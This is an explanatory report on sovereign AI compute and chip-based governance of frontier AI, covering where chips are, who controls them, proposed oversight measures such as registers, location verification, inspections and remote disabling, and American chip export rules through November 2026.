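# Sovereign Compute and Compute-Based AI Safety Governance: Lessons from Uranium Enrichment and Fuel Banks

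## Computing power, national control and nuclear fuel: the background

Compute is the computing capacity that companies and governments use to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems. It consists mostly of specialised chips in large data centres. Sovereign compute is compute that a state controls to some degree, because the data centre is on its territory, a domestic company owns or operates it, or the state's law applies to it. Compute governance means overseeing AI by tracking, limiting or inspecting the compute it needs. It mainly concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

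Sovereign compute and compute-based AI safety governance concern the same machines. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (Syed, Silaghi and colleagues, 2026) counts more than $200 billion in state-led AI commitments announced between 2024 and 2026 by governments in the Global South alone, though the sums announced often exceed what is spent. Many proposals for making frontier AI safe assume that somebody outside the host country, the state where a data centre stands, will know where the chips are and have some say over who uses them. With nuclear fuel, states have faced a similar conflict between national control and outside oversight since the 1950s, and their attempts to resolve it have left a long record.

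### Why frontier AI needs so many chips

A modern AI model is a neural network, which uses a very long list of numbers, called weights, to turn an input into an output. Training a language model involves feeding the network a piece of text, comparing its guess at the next word with the actual word, and adjusting the weights slightly to improve the next guess. This is repeated over trillions of words. Nearly all the work is multiplying large tables of numbers, which can be split efficiently across many processors running in parallel. Graphics processing units (GPUs), originally built to draw images, work this way. Their use for neural networks around 2010 to 2012 began the current era of AI (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 2024).

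Chips that train one model together must exchange results constantly, so developers usually put them at a single site with fast links between them. Running a finished model also takes compute, and a popular service runs many copies at once.

The compute used to train the most notable AI models has grown about 4.1-fold a year since 2010, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). At that rate, training compute grows more than a millionfold in ten years. If current trends continue, the leading AI supercomputer of 2030 will contain two million chips, cost $200 billion and draw 9 gigawatts, roughly the output of nine large nuclear reactors.

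Analysts count compute in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would supply the same computing power. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that the world had 17.1 million H100-equivalents. That figure will soon be out of date, because the computing power of the chips sold each quarter doubles about every nine months, as Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, found in October 2026. Even so, the think tank CNAS (2026) reported in May that American AI companies could not get enough chips. *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment study by Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), estimates that the largest American technology firms will spend some $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, about 2 per cent of the country's economic output.

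This supply depends on very few companies. The American firm Nvidia accounts for over 60 per cent of the world's AI compute, and Google and Amazon supply much of the rest with chips of their own design. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, and it relies on the Dutch firm ASML for the machines that print the finest circuit patterns. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that China's main AI chip designer, Huawei, will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

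### Where the chips are

In May 2025 almost three quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters, measured by performance, were in the United States, and less than 5 per cent were in the European Union. All the major publicly reported AI data centres in Europe combined appear to have less computing power than one site in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Amazon runs for the AI developer Anthropic. Phillips-Robins and colleagues found no public reports of a major AI cluster operating in Australia, Italy or South Korea.

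A newer estimate from Epoch AI is based on customs records and production data instead of known clusters. By this estimate, 72 per cent of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips China makes itself. The American share is almost the same under both methods, but China's is less certain. The cluster data gave China 15 per cent, but staff at the US Federal Reserve (2026) treat Chinese cluster figures as a lower bound because they cover only verified systems.

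Ownership has become more concentrated as well. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Smaller countries mostly rent AI compute from such firms. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reported an Oxford University count of 225 cloud regions, the clusters of data centres from which providers serve customers. Of these, 132 had AI chips, in 33 countries, and only 24 countries had chips suited to training models.

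### Five layers of control

A data centre's location does not determine who controls its chips. Suppose a data centre stands in one country, an investment fund from a second country owns it, an American cloud company runs it, Nvidia supplied the chips, and the customers mostly use a Californian company's model. Five parties have some power over what happens there, and three governments can act through them.

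Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu's *AI Compute Sovereignty* measures a country's compute sovereignty by the compute on its territory, the nationality of the data centres' owners and the nationality of the chip suppliers. Who operates the machines and who grants access to the models also matter for oversight.

A state has its most direct powers over data centres on its own territory. It can tax them, inspect them, cut off their electricity or send in the police. A data centre's owner has the right to choose customers and sell the equipment, and the owner's home state can regulate the owner as a company.

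The operator's staff run the system day to day, hold the administrative passwords, know who the customers are, and can shut a customer out within minutes. International law allows a state to regulate its own nationals abroad, including companies, so an operator can be bound by its home government's rules when it runs a data centre in another country. Several countries, including the United States and China, already compel their companies to hand over data wherever they store it. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, catalogued 775 existing and planned data centre projects outside the United States. American companies operated 18 per cent of the projects but 48 per cent by investment value, and 56 per cent by value among projects with reported AI uses. These figures are rough because the study used investment as a stand-in for compute, its data collection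 ended in 2024, and 53 per cent of the projects had no identified operator. Even so, they suggest that a data centre on a country's soil is not necessarily under its control.

Control over chip supply works mainly before delivery. The supplier's home state can refuse an export licence, which a seller needs to ship controlled goods abroad, and the United States has used that power heavily. Control is weaker after delivery, but some remains because operators need software updates and replace their chips every few years.

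Access to models is what plans to build national computing capacity most often overlook. A state may own a large data centre but have no frontier model to run in it. Developers of the strongest models generally keep the weights private and sell access over a network, and they can withdraw that access. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, remove this dependence but are somewhat less capable.

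States often gain control of one layer of the AI supply chain while depending on foreign companies for another. Singapore funded SEA-LION, a family of language models, to build sovereign capability, but trained the first version on Nvidia chips in Amazon's cloud (Chavez 2024, *Sovereign AI in a Hybrid World*). Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI now market sovereignty packages to governments, but according to Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*, these often shift a country's dependence rather than end it. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, link Swiss-headquartered companies to nine positions in the supply chain but find only one activity on Swiss territory. For Vietnam, they link domestically headquartered companies to one position and find four activities on its territory. They note that neither a headquarters nor a factory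 establishes government control by itself.

### Why states want compute at home

Security is the reason officials discuss least. A defence ministry that analyses military data in a foreign company's cloud risks leaks and remote interference, and there are similar worries about power grids and emergency services. Very few governments mention defence or intelligence when they announce AI infrastructure, but Chavez thinks these aims are probably in the background.

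They speak more openly about being cut off. The Japanese developers of Fugaku-LLM, a model trained on a national supercomputer, wanted one that did not rely on foreign technology. Australia's national science agency warned that foreign models might be "made too costly, inaccessible or abruptly changed in some way". The worry has grown since. American export controls, tariffs and threats against close partners, including over Greenland, have made allies doubt that American technology will stay available, argue Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?*

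Governments also expect data centres to bring tax revenue and construction work, and hope that local compute will keep researchers and start-ups from leaving. Canada wants to direct capacity to researchers and young firms that cannot afford commercial prices. Energy-rich states hope to export computing services, but *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough*, a World Bank paper (Lokshin, 2026), casts doubt on their prospects. In its trade model of 85 countries, production costs differed by only 12 to 20 per cent, because chips make up most of the cost and sell at a world price. Modest problems with regulation, financing or trust cancelled the benefit of cheap power. This result comes from a calibrated model, not observed trade, so it cannot rule out a successful exporter, but it does suggest that buyers care more about whether they can trust the host than about its electricity price.

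Some governments also want a say in international AI rules. Talks on AI have mostly involved the countries that build it, and a country with its own compute or models can argue that it should take part. Tanner and colleagues describe this as something governments believe, and it is far from obvious that a mid-sized data centre gives a country influence over standards. They also list the protection of national languages and culture as a motive, though this has more to do with training data and models than with data centres. They warn that governments can use sovereignty as cover for surveillance, censorship or protectionism.

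These aims require control at different layers. To collect tax revenue, a state only needs the data centres to be on its territory. Protection against foreign snooping depends largely on who operates them. Guarding against a cut-off requires control from chip supply to the models, which almost no country can achieve alone because the supply chain has too many chokepoints. Tanner and colleagues therefore recommend "managed interdependence", in which a state maps its dependencies, spreads them over several partners and insists on being able to switch between them.

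### Why regulators want to use compute

In a 2024 paper, Sastry and colleagues from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and several universities set out what became the standard case for governing AI through its hardware. They compared data, algorithms and computing power, the three technical inputs to AI. Anyone can copy data, algorithms and trained models at almost no cost and without depriving others of them, whereas chips are physical objects. From this difference they derived four properties of computing power.

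Compute is detectable because a frontier training run needs thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity in one place. Even without inspection rights, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* project used satellite images and permit records to cover an estimated 44 per cent of global AI compute at 86 sites by September 2026, leaving more than half unaccounted for. Compute is also quantifiable, because a regulator can count chips, multiply by their speed and the hours they run, and write the result into a rule as a threshold. It is excludable because a supplier can withhold chips from a particular buyer. Its supply chain is concentrated, so a government that influences a handful of companies can affect the whole market.

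The paper argues that, together, these properties could help policymakers see who is building powerful systems, for example through an international chip registry or reports from cloud providers. They could also help policymakers steer computing capacity towards beneficial uses and enforce limits, perhaps by requiring several parties to approve a risky training run. The paper's authors disagreed about which of these measures would be desirable.

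They also warned that monitoring may expose private data and commercial secrets, and that control over chips may concentrate power in whoever exercises it. Some dangerous systems, such as specialised models for military use, may need little compute. Better algorithms also keep lowering the amount of compute a given capability requires, and cleaner training data can let a small model perform as well as a large one. The *AI Index Report 2026* notes that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B matched Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters, and attributes this to how its developers pruned, deduplicated and curated the data. Compute thresholds are therefore better at identifying frontier models than models that reach similar capabilities a year or two later.

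They also warn that controls give states a reason to evade the controls or build a separate supply chain. The excludability that regulators value puts other governments in danger of being cut off, and each use of the controls strengthens the argument for compute that no foreigner can withhold.

### The nuclear parallel

Sastry and colleagues devote an appendix to comparing chips with uranium. The comparison recurs throughout this debate, although chips differ from uranium in ways that limit it. Natural uranium is about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need 3 to 5 per cent, and weapons typically use about 90 per cent. Enrichment raises the share, now mostly in centrifuges that spin uranium gas at high speed to separate the lighter isotope from the heavier. The same kind of centrifuge can make reactor fuel or weapons material, so a state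 that can enrich uranium for its power stations has mastered most of what it needs to enrich uranium for a bomb, and its neighbours have to judge what it intends.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, is the main international agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons. States without nuclear weapons renounce them, and the five recognised nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) agree to pursue disarmament talks. Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy. In return, Article III obliges the non-nuclear states to accept safeguards, the accounting and inspections by which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. The treaty does not mention enrichment, and Iran and the United States have disputed for two decades whether the right covers it. Other states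 accepted less than full national control in exchange for reliable fuel supplies, through shared ownership of plants or a fuel bank, a reserve from which a state can buy if its normal supplier cuts it off for political reasons.

Compute has no such treaty. Governments are setting its terms through export licences, investment deals and national programmes, often without saying which layer of control they mean to keep. The question is whether a state can have enough control over compute to meet the needs that lead it to build its own, while other states can still see and limit the uses that endanger them. If both are not possible, the question is what the state would accept in exchange for giving up some control.

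## What chip-based oversight of frontier AI would ask of a host country

No complete system of chip-based oversight exists, but researchers have proposed its parts, and their proposals overlap enough to describe as one regime. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposed international agreements on frontier AI. Seven include a register of chip locations, and seven provide for inspections of data centres. Only four require an authority to approve training runs in advance, and only four include a switch that shuts chips down.

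A chip-based regime has to bring newly made chips under oversight, find the chips already in use, and ensure that known chips are not used for prohibited work. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that tracking new chips and supervising known ones would both be feasible today, if necessary by halting production or cutting a site's power. Finding undeclared chips is the weak point, and it gets harder as better algorithms shrink the facility needed for a dangerous model. Their analysis is purely technical and does not address sovereignty, which is the first difficulty for a host country.

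*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 mechanisms by how close they are to deployment. "Deployable now" means working systems exist. "Near-term" means engineers still have work to do but need no new research. "Needs research" describes a plausible idea without a working prototype, and "speculative" describes an idea with no clear path to a prototype. The table combines these ratings with the burden each measure would place on a host country and the difference it makes if a domestic company or the state owns the chips.

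| Measure | What the host country gives up | Readiness, as Ansari rates it | Effect of domestic ownership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Number, type and owner of its advanced chips | Near-term | Little at import, harder on resale |
| Data centre reports | Size, power use and large customers of its sites | Deployable now; identity checks on customers near-term | Harder |
| Location verification | A foreign record of roughly where its chips are | Near-term in software; tamper-resistant hardware needs research | None |
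| Training threshold | Notice of its largest AI projects, or a veto over them | Deployable now for reporting; needs research if chips enforce it | Harder |
| Workload checks | Evidence of what its clusters compute | Deployable now with a cooperative operator; proof of training needs research | Harder |
| Inspections | Entry for foreign inspectors | Deployable now | Slightly harder |
| Remote disabling | The power to stop its chips | Needs research; politically speculative | None |

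Most of these measures only give outsiders information, and the host can keep running what it likes until someone acts on that information. Foreign approval of training runs and remote disabling, however, give outsiders control over the machines.

### Registers and reports

In a chip register, each advanced chip has an identifier, and makers, sellers and resellers log every transfer until somebody scraps the chip. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, thinks reports from six companies (Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta) would be enough to begin. If a chip went missing, its last recorded holder would be responsible, so every holder would have a reason to check the next buyer.

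The host concedes little when the chips arrive, since the seller already knows the buyer. It concedes more later, when it has to make domestic owners report the chips they resell or retire to a foreign register. The register would also include purchases by the host's armed forces unless the agreement exempted them, and each exemption would make the count less reliable.

A new register would include chips already in use only if their owners declared them. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributes about 1.1 million of the rest to China. The other 3.4 million belong to smaller known companies and unidentified owners.

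Reports on data centres are easier to start, because cloud operators already record chip-hours, network layout and power draw for billing. In October 2023 an American executive order required operators to report any cluster above 10²⁰ operations per second with fast internal networking. That is roughly 50,000 to 100,000 H100 chips, depending on the precision of the arithmetic. The Trump administration revoked the order in January 2025. Ansari treats the order as evidence that such reporting is administratively workable, though nobody tested whether the reports would be accurate if an operator had something to hide.

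How much a government can learn about a data centre depends on who operates it. If an American cloud company runs a site abroad, the US government may learn more about it than the host government knows. A domestic operator answers only to the host, so outsiders get the information only if the host passes a law requiring the operator to report it and agrees to share it. A state that builds domestically operated compute therefore gains control over who has this information, and outside overseers lose some control over it.

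### Location verification and the Chip Security Act

The best-developed method of location verification relies on the speed of light. A trusted server sends a chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back, and the server times the round trip. Light covers 300 kilometres in a thousandth of a second, so if the reply arrives within four thousandths of a second, the chip is at most 600 kilometres away. Using several servers can narrow the area.

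Nvidia's H100 already contains secure hardware that could do the signing. Ansari cites an estimate by Brass and Aarne that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years. The method can confirm which country or region a chip is in without revealing the building, which makes it one of the less intrusive measures. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) identifies keeping the secret key inside the chip as the main security concern.

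Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen were more guarded in *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 study from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. They concluded that timed signals, backed by physical inspections to follow up leads, were the most robust option and affordable, though at a "non-trivial cost". They expected the system to produce leads for investigators and raise smugglers' costs, but warned that the debate had given too little attention to its shortcomings. They advised the US government to let companies try different methods before requiring one, and to have a certified third party run the servers.

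In the United States, the Chip Security Act would write such checks into law. Lawmakers introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version in March 2026. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require a security mechanism for advanced chips that go abroad, choosing among several kinds that include audits at the buyer's site and timed signals. Rehman (2026), a blogger who disclaims legal expertise, notes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the bill calls only for "periodic" audits and does not require them to be unannounced. The criticism is fair, because an audit with ample warning provides much weaker evidence.

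In a March 2026 letter opposing the bill, the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". In November Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and cosponsor, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia representatives had privately assured him the company could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Still, his account fits the engineering studies better than the association's letter does.

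As of 5 December 2026 the bill was not law. Negotiators were considering adding it to the annual defence bill, whose final text they expected to publish that month. On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for adding a group of chip-control measures to the defence bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

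The host government has no part in this arrangement. The March text covers chips that owners transfer "to or within a foreign country", so it would apply to a sale between two Brazilian companies in São Paulo. Domestic ownership makes no difference because the duty applies to the chip. Having a third party run the servers would not reassure the host much if Washington certifies that party.

### Training thresholds

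A training threshold is the number of arithmetic operations used in training above which a developer takes on extra duties. The European Union's AI Act sets the threshold at 10²⁵ and presumes that general-purpose models above it pose systemic risk. Their developers must assess and reduce those risks and report serious incidents. Quartz (2026) reported in June that Anthropic had proposed the same threshold for mandatory testing in the United States, limited to companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in AI research spending.

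These duties fall on companies, under each country's own law. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, found that American state laws and international laws repeatedly require safety plans, publication of those plans, and risk assessments. A host country can adopt similar rules without conceding anything to outsiders, but it begins to make concessions when it accepts a threshold that others set or promises to pass on what its developers report.

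Training compute is growing about fourfold a year, so a compute threshold set at the frontier falls to a tenth of the frontier level in about 20 months and covers many more models than its drafters intended. Regulators also depend on developers' own figures. Ansari found that the European Union, the United States and Britain all lacked an independent technical way to check them.

Belfield suggests that notification could develop into approval. A developer would first give notice of a large training run, later submit a structured argument that it was acceptably safe, and eventually wait for permission, as operators of nuclear plants do. The host country keeps control if its own regulator grants the permission. Some researchers propose that a run should start only after several governments have each approved it with a cryptographic signature. Ansari rates this speculative. Nobody has built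 a prototype, or settled who would sign and what would happen if a signatory did not reply.

Domestic ownership makes foreign approval harder to accept. A government that has paid for a national cluster would need outsiders' permission to use it, often for the project that justified the expense.

### Checks on what a cluster is computing

Training a model puts a different load on the machines than running a finished one. In a study Ansari cites, software using only data on power use, network traffic and chip activity distinguished training from other work with 95 per cent accuracy across ten types of model. The operators in that study were cooperating, and nobody has systematically tested such software against an operator who was not.

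Scher and Thiergart describe a stronger method, in which the data centre logs what its chips do and a verifier re-runs a sample of the logged jobs to check the log. The operator then shows that too few chip-hours remain unexplained for a prohibited run. Suppose a site has 10,000 H100 chips, each performing about 10¹⁵ operations per second. In 30 days they could perform about 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations, enough to cross the European threshold. If the verifier confirms 90 per cent of the work, the unexplained remainder is 2.6 × 10²⁴, about a quarter of the threshold. Over four months the same 10 per cent would reach the threshold, so the unexplained share has to be smaller when the accounting period is longer.

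Re-running jobs requires a data centre that both sides trust not to leak code, which Scher and Thiergart call a tall order. A possible substitute is a small guard processor in a sealed casing beside each chip, which would record what the chip did and prove it without revealing the content. Scher and Thiergart think one version could be ready for testing in under two years and then fitted to existing chips. Ansari rates the idea as needing research and quotes its designers' warning that early versions may have to compromise on security.

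Companies within one country could adopt similar bookkeeping sooner. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI developers log every workload and publish audited figures for how much compute goes to making models more capable. They judge that the basic method would not be robust enough to verify a slowdown, but that extra measures could limit the error to about 6 per cent. Nobody has tried the proposal at a large developer.

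Workload checks are the most sensitive of the information measures for a host country. They concern what its ministries, hospitals and companies do with their computers, and keeping that information from foreigners was a main reason to build domestic compute. An American company that operates a site already holds much of the relevant data, but if the state operates its own cluster, outsiders see nothing without the state's consent.

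One alternative that needs less information is to group chips in sets of, say, 128, with fast links inside each set and slow links to the outside. The sets could still run a finished model for users but could not efficiently train a large one together. Scher and Thiergart consider this promising because the verifier needs physical access but no access to code. It would suit a country that mainly wants to run models for its own citizens, and Belfield suggests that suppliers could sell such limited chips to states that would not otherwise qualify. Ansari is more sceptical because building the limit into the chip itself is still speculative, and improvements in training across slow connections could make it obsolete.

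### Inspections

Inspectors can visit a data centre, count the chips and install cameras to confirm that none leave, all without new technology. Scher and Thiergart argue that this kind of access can often substitute for technology that is not ready. A host can admit inspectors now or wait years for devices that would let it keep them out.

States have often refused on-site inspections. Belfield notes that Soviet objections to them held up arms control agreements during the Cold War, and that American drug companies lobbied in the 1990s against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention for fear of losing trade secrets. Belfield therefore proposes inspecting only the largest clusters, and perhaps only randomly chosen racks, to check whether anyone has tampered with the monitoring equipment. Foreign officials need the host country's consent to enter, whoever owns the site. Ownership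 still makes a small difference, because a foreign supplier can more easily write access into a contract with a private data centre than into one with a defence ministry.

### Remote disabling

Remote disabling makes buying a chip more like leasing it. In one design, a chip has a limited allowance of computation, which an authority renews by sending a digitally signed licence. Without a new licence, the chip slows or stops. In a version from RAND, an American research institute, it drops to 1 per cent of normal performance. Intel already sells processors with features that customers unlock by licence.

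Another design spreads thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each able to halt an essential part of it. Each block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up 400 million of the 80 billion on an H100, or half a per cent. The blocks would therefore fit easily, but developing and deploying them would take years. Ansari cites an estimate that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and that it would take another four years before enough chips contained them. If work began in January 2027, the mechanism would be widespread between mid-2032 and the start of 2035.

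A country that rents compute from a foreign cloud already risks losing access, since the provider can suspend its account. Buying chips and running them at home removes that risk, which is one of the strongest reasons to buy. Remote disabling would bring it back by building a shutoff into the chip, beyond the control of the owner, the operator and the host's courts. This makes remote disabling much harder to accept than a register, even for a government that has no intention of misusing its chips.

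### Belfield's agency and treaty

Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, proposes combining several of these measures to offer states advanced chips and other benefits in return for adequate oversight of frontier AI. An International AI Agency, modelled on the IAEA, would set common safety standards, check that states and companies met them, and spread the benefits of AI through training, shared projects and help with computing infrastructure. Members of a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the NPT, would sell large quantities of the most advanced chips only to states whose oversight the agency had found adequate.

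The founding members would be the states that control chip production: the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Other states could join as importers. Belfield would prefer a forum including every frontier AI power but expects China to stay out at first, because of its rivalry with the United States, its objection to the existing chip controls and fears of espionage.

| | What it gives up | What it receives |
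|---|---|---|
| Chip-producing state | Sales to states that fail the agency's checks | Assurance that buyers oversee frontier AI; no competition from unregulated "compute havens" |
| Importing state | Domestic rules on frontier training, a record of its advanced chips, monitoring and eventually inspections | Continued access to large quantities of advanced chips, and a share in the agency's programmes |
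| State that stays out | Access to large quantities of advanced chips | Freedom from the agency's rules, and a way back in if it later complies |

The penalty works because operators must keep replacing their chips, so a stockpile would not protect a state for long. The agreement would cover about one in 400,000 chips made, so ordinary electronics would be unaffected.

The plan would start with national AI safety institutes testing models and agreeing on methods, which international summits would turn into standards. Remote monitoring would follow, then trial inspections. The chip agreement would begin with a register and random audits, and would withhold chips from outsiders only at the end. Belfield expects this to take years or decades, and notes that the IAEA needed 13 years to agree on its model text for inspections.

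Belfield admits three drawbacks. Like existing export controls, the agreement would encourage smuggling and rival chip industries. It could look as unfair as the NPT because it gives some states permissions that it denies to others, and large importers such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia might resent it. China might see it as another hostile act, though Belfield replies that the agreement would offer China a way back, which the present controls do not.

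The proposal assumes that AI capability will continue to depend heavily on increasing compute. It also relied on American rules that Washington revoked four months after the paper's date. An importing state would accept permanent inspection in return for chips from a supplier whose domestic oversight had just changed with an election.

### Objections and replies

Belfield's list of founding members is short, and the United States has the strongest position among them. Ansari regards the resulting concentration of power as a political problem that better engineering cannot solve. The designers of the sealed guard processor concede that states would see fully automatic enforcement on the chip as a violation of sovereignty. They propose requiring approval from all or most of a group of governments before the mechanism acts, so that no single state controls it. Nobody has worked out that design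 in detail, and it would not stop the United States from withholding the next shipment of chips on its own.

The Chatham House commentary *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) shares the allies' doubts about American reliability. It favours several layers of control, including compute thresholds and checks on who uses frontier models through the cloud, with no single country running them all. This would limit the concentration of power better than a promise of American restraint, but several governments would first have to build layers of their own.

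The proposals try to protect privacy by technical means. Location signals can be anonymous, and a usage report can show that a chip was busy without showing what it did. Ansari accepts that these measures help but thinks that, whatever the device, a verifier that learns less about a computation can confirm less about it.

Countries with little compute have a different complaint, because a regime built on chips gives them almost no voice. Ansari cites work by Lehdonvirta and colleagues that divides them into the "Compute South", countries that can run models in their data centres but are poorly placed to shape how developers build them, and the "Compute Desert", countries that have no advanced chips to govern. Belfield replies that the agency would have a duty to share benefits, and the paper mentions a French proposal for a "1% AI" fund to pay for computing infrastructure in poorer countries.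 This reply is weak as it stands, because a country that imports few chips has little to offer in the exchange, and nothing in the proposal fixes how much it would receive.

### Who now asks for controls

Pressure to slow frontier AI grew sharply in 2026, but compute plays a smaller part in it than the research literature suggests. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter asking the American government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The letter does not mention any compute measures. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took pacing to mean controlling when AI systems above a given capability appear in a jurisdiction, and suggested starting with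 domestic rules.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and one of the signatories, set out a plan in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). AI companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He called verification a serious difficulty in that last step.

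Amodei's November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), proposed five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI systems that improve AI, and a limit on the overall pace. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that government could block a model's release or an internal training run if the risk to the public was unacceptable. In September Amodei had considered capping the compute that companies use to make models more capable. He now prefers to block models that reach a given capability without matching safeguards, according to *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026). The American government would hold the power to block training runs by American developers.

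Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that the company currently winning the AI race should set its speed. Amodei partly meets this objection in his November essay by calling for binding law and saying that nobody should rely on large technology companies to regulate themselves. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks a domestic slowdown cannot last long enough, because the American lead over China is too short. Making the risk very small would take many years, and so would probably require an international agreement. Under such an agreement, the registers, workload checks and inspections would matter far more than they do in Amodei's plan.

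Amodei's November proposals would regulate compute mainly by limiting China's access to it, through strong export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment and a block on Chinese access to data centres over the network. A data centre in a third country, whoever owned it, would have to refuse Chinese customers and possibly prove that it had done so, and the host government would have had no vote on the rule.

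## American chip export rules from January 2025 to November 2026

Since 19 November 2026, anyone sending advanced chips to a data centre that will serve Chinese companies on a large scale has needed an American licence, wherever the data centre is. The requirement was the American government's second attempt in two years to decide how much compute other countries may have and who may use it. The first was the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, in which the outgoing Biden administration set a numerical cap on compute for most countries. The Trump administration never enforced the rule.

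Both rules come from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls. BIS can control chips that never enter the United States. If a factory in Taiwan makes an advanced chip with American software or machinery, American law treats it as an American product, and practically every leading AI chip is made with one or the other. The law also covers resale from one foreign country to another, and between two companies in the same foreign country.

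### Three tiers of countries

BIS first restricted sales of AI chips to China in October 2022 and added other countries a year later. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the Diffusion Rule, required a licence for sales to every country, with some exceptions. It sorted countries into three groups, which commentators called tiers.

The top tier consisted of the United States and 18 partners: Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea, Taiwan, Britain and eleven other European countries. Companies from these countries could buy chips without a licence if they promised neither to resell them outside the tier nor to rent outsiders enough compute to train a frontier model. The bottom tier was China, Macau and the other countries under an American arms embargo, such as Russia and Iran, for which BIS would normally refuse licences. The middle tier was every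 other country, including India, Israel, Switzerland and Yemen.

A country qualified for the top tier if its government had measures against diversion and its companies were likely to use AI in ways that served shared interests. Poland and the Baltic states were not in the top tier, although they are NATO members and strong supporters of American security policy. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* inferred that BIS also wanted partners whose export enforcement closely matched its own.

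BIS reasoned that training the most advanced models takes very large clusters, and that any cluster abroad adds some risk of theft or diversion, even in an allied country. It therefore wanted the largest clusters to stay in low-risk places. The rule did not restrict other countries from using the resulting models over a network. It did require a licence to send the weights of the most advanced closed-weight models abroad, but exempted open-weight models.

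### The caps in numbers

The caps used total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 15,824. A middle-tier country could have up to 790 million TPP installed by the end of 2027, equal to about 49,900 H100s, or 0.3 per cent of the 17.1 million H100-equivalents that Stanford HAI counted worldwide. A single buyer could also import up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or 1,700 H100s, after only notifying BIS, and those chips did not count towards the cap.

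CSIS warned that the cap would allow fewer chips as they improved, since 790 million TPP covers about 22,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips but only 13,200 of the later GB300s. This matters less than CSIS suggests, because the total computing power is the same. The more serious problem for a middle-tier country was the growth of the largest training runs. Their compute grows about fourfold a year, so in two years a fixed allowance loses about 94 per cent of its value relative to them.

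The cap would still have restrained a determined government only loosely. If a state had put its whole allowance into one cluster, it could have performed 10²⁶ operations, the level at which the rule treated a model as frontier, in 23 days at full speed. Training runs use only part of a chip's top speed, so two months is more realistic. The cap would have hurt a country with many commercial data centres much more.

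Companies could avoid the national cap by qualifying as "validated" users, on terms that favoured American and allied operators. A company from a top-tier country could obtain one authorisation to build almost anywhere outside the bottom tier. It had to keep at least 75 per cent of its computing power in top-tier countries and could put no more than 7 per cent in any single country outside them. American companies also had to keep at least half in the United States. An American cloud provider with a million H100s could therefore install 70,000 in Malaysia, more than Malaysia's national allowance.

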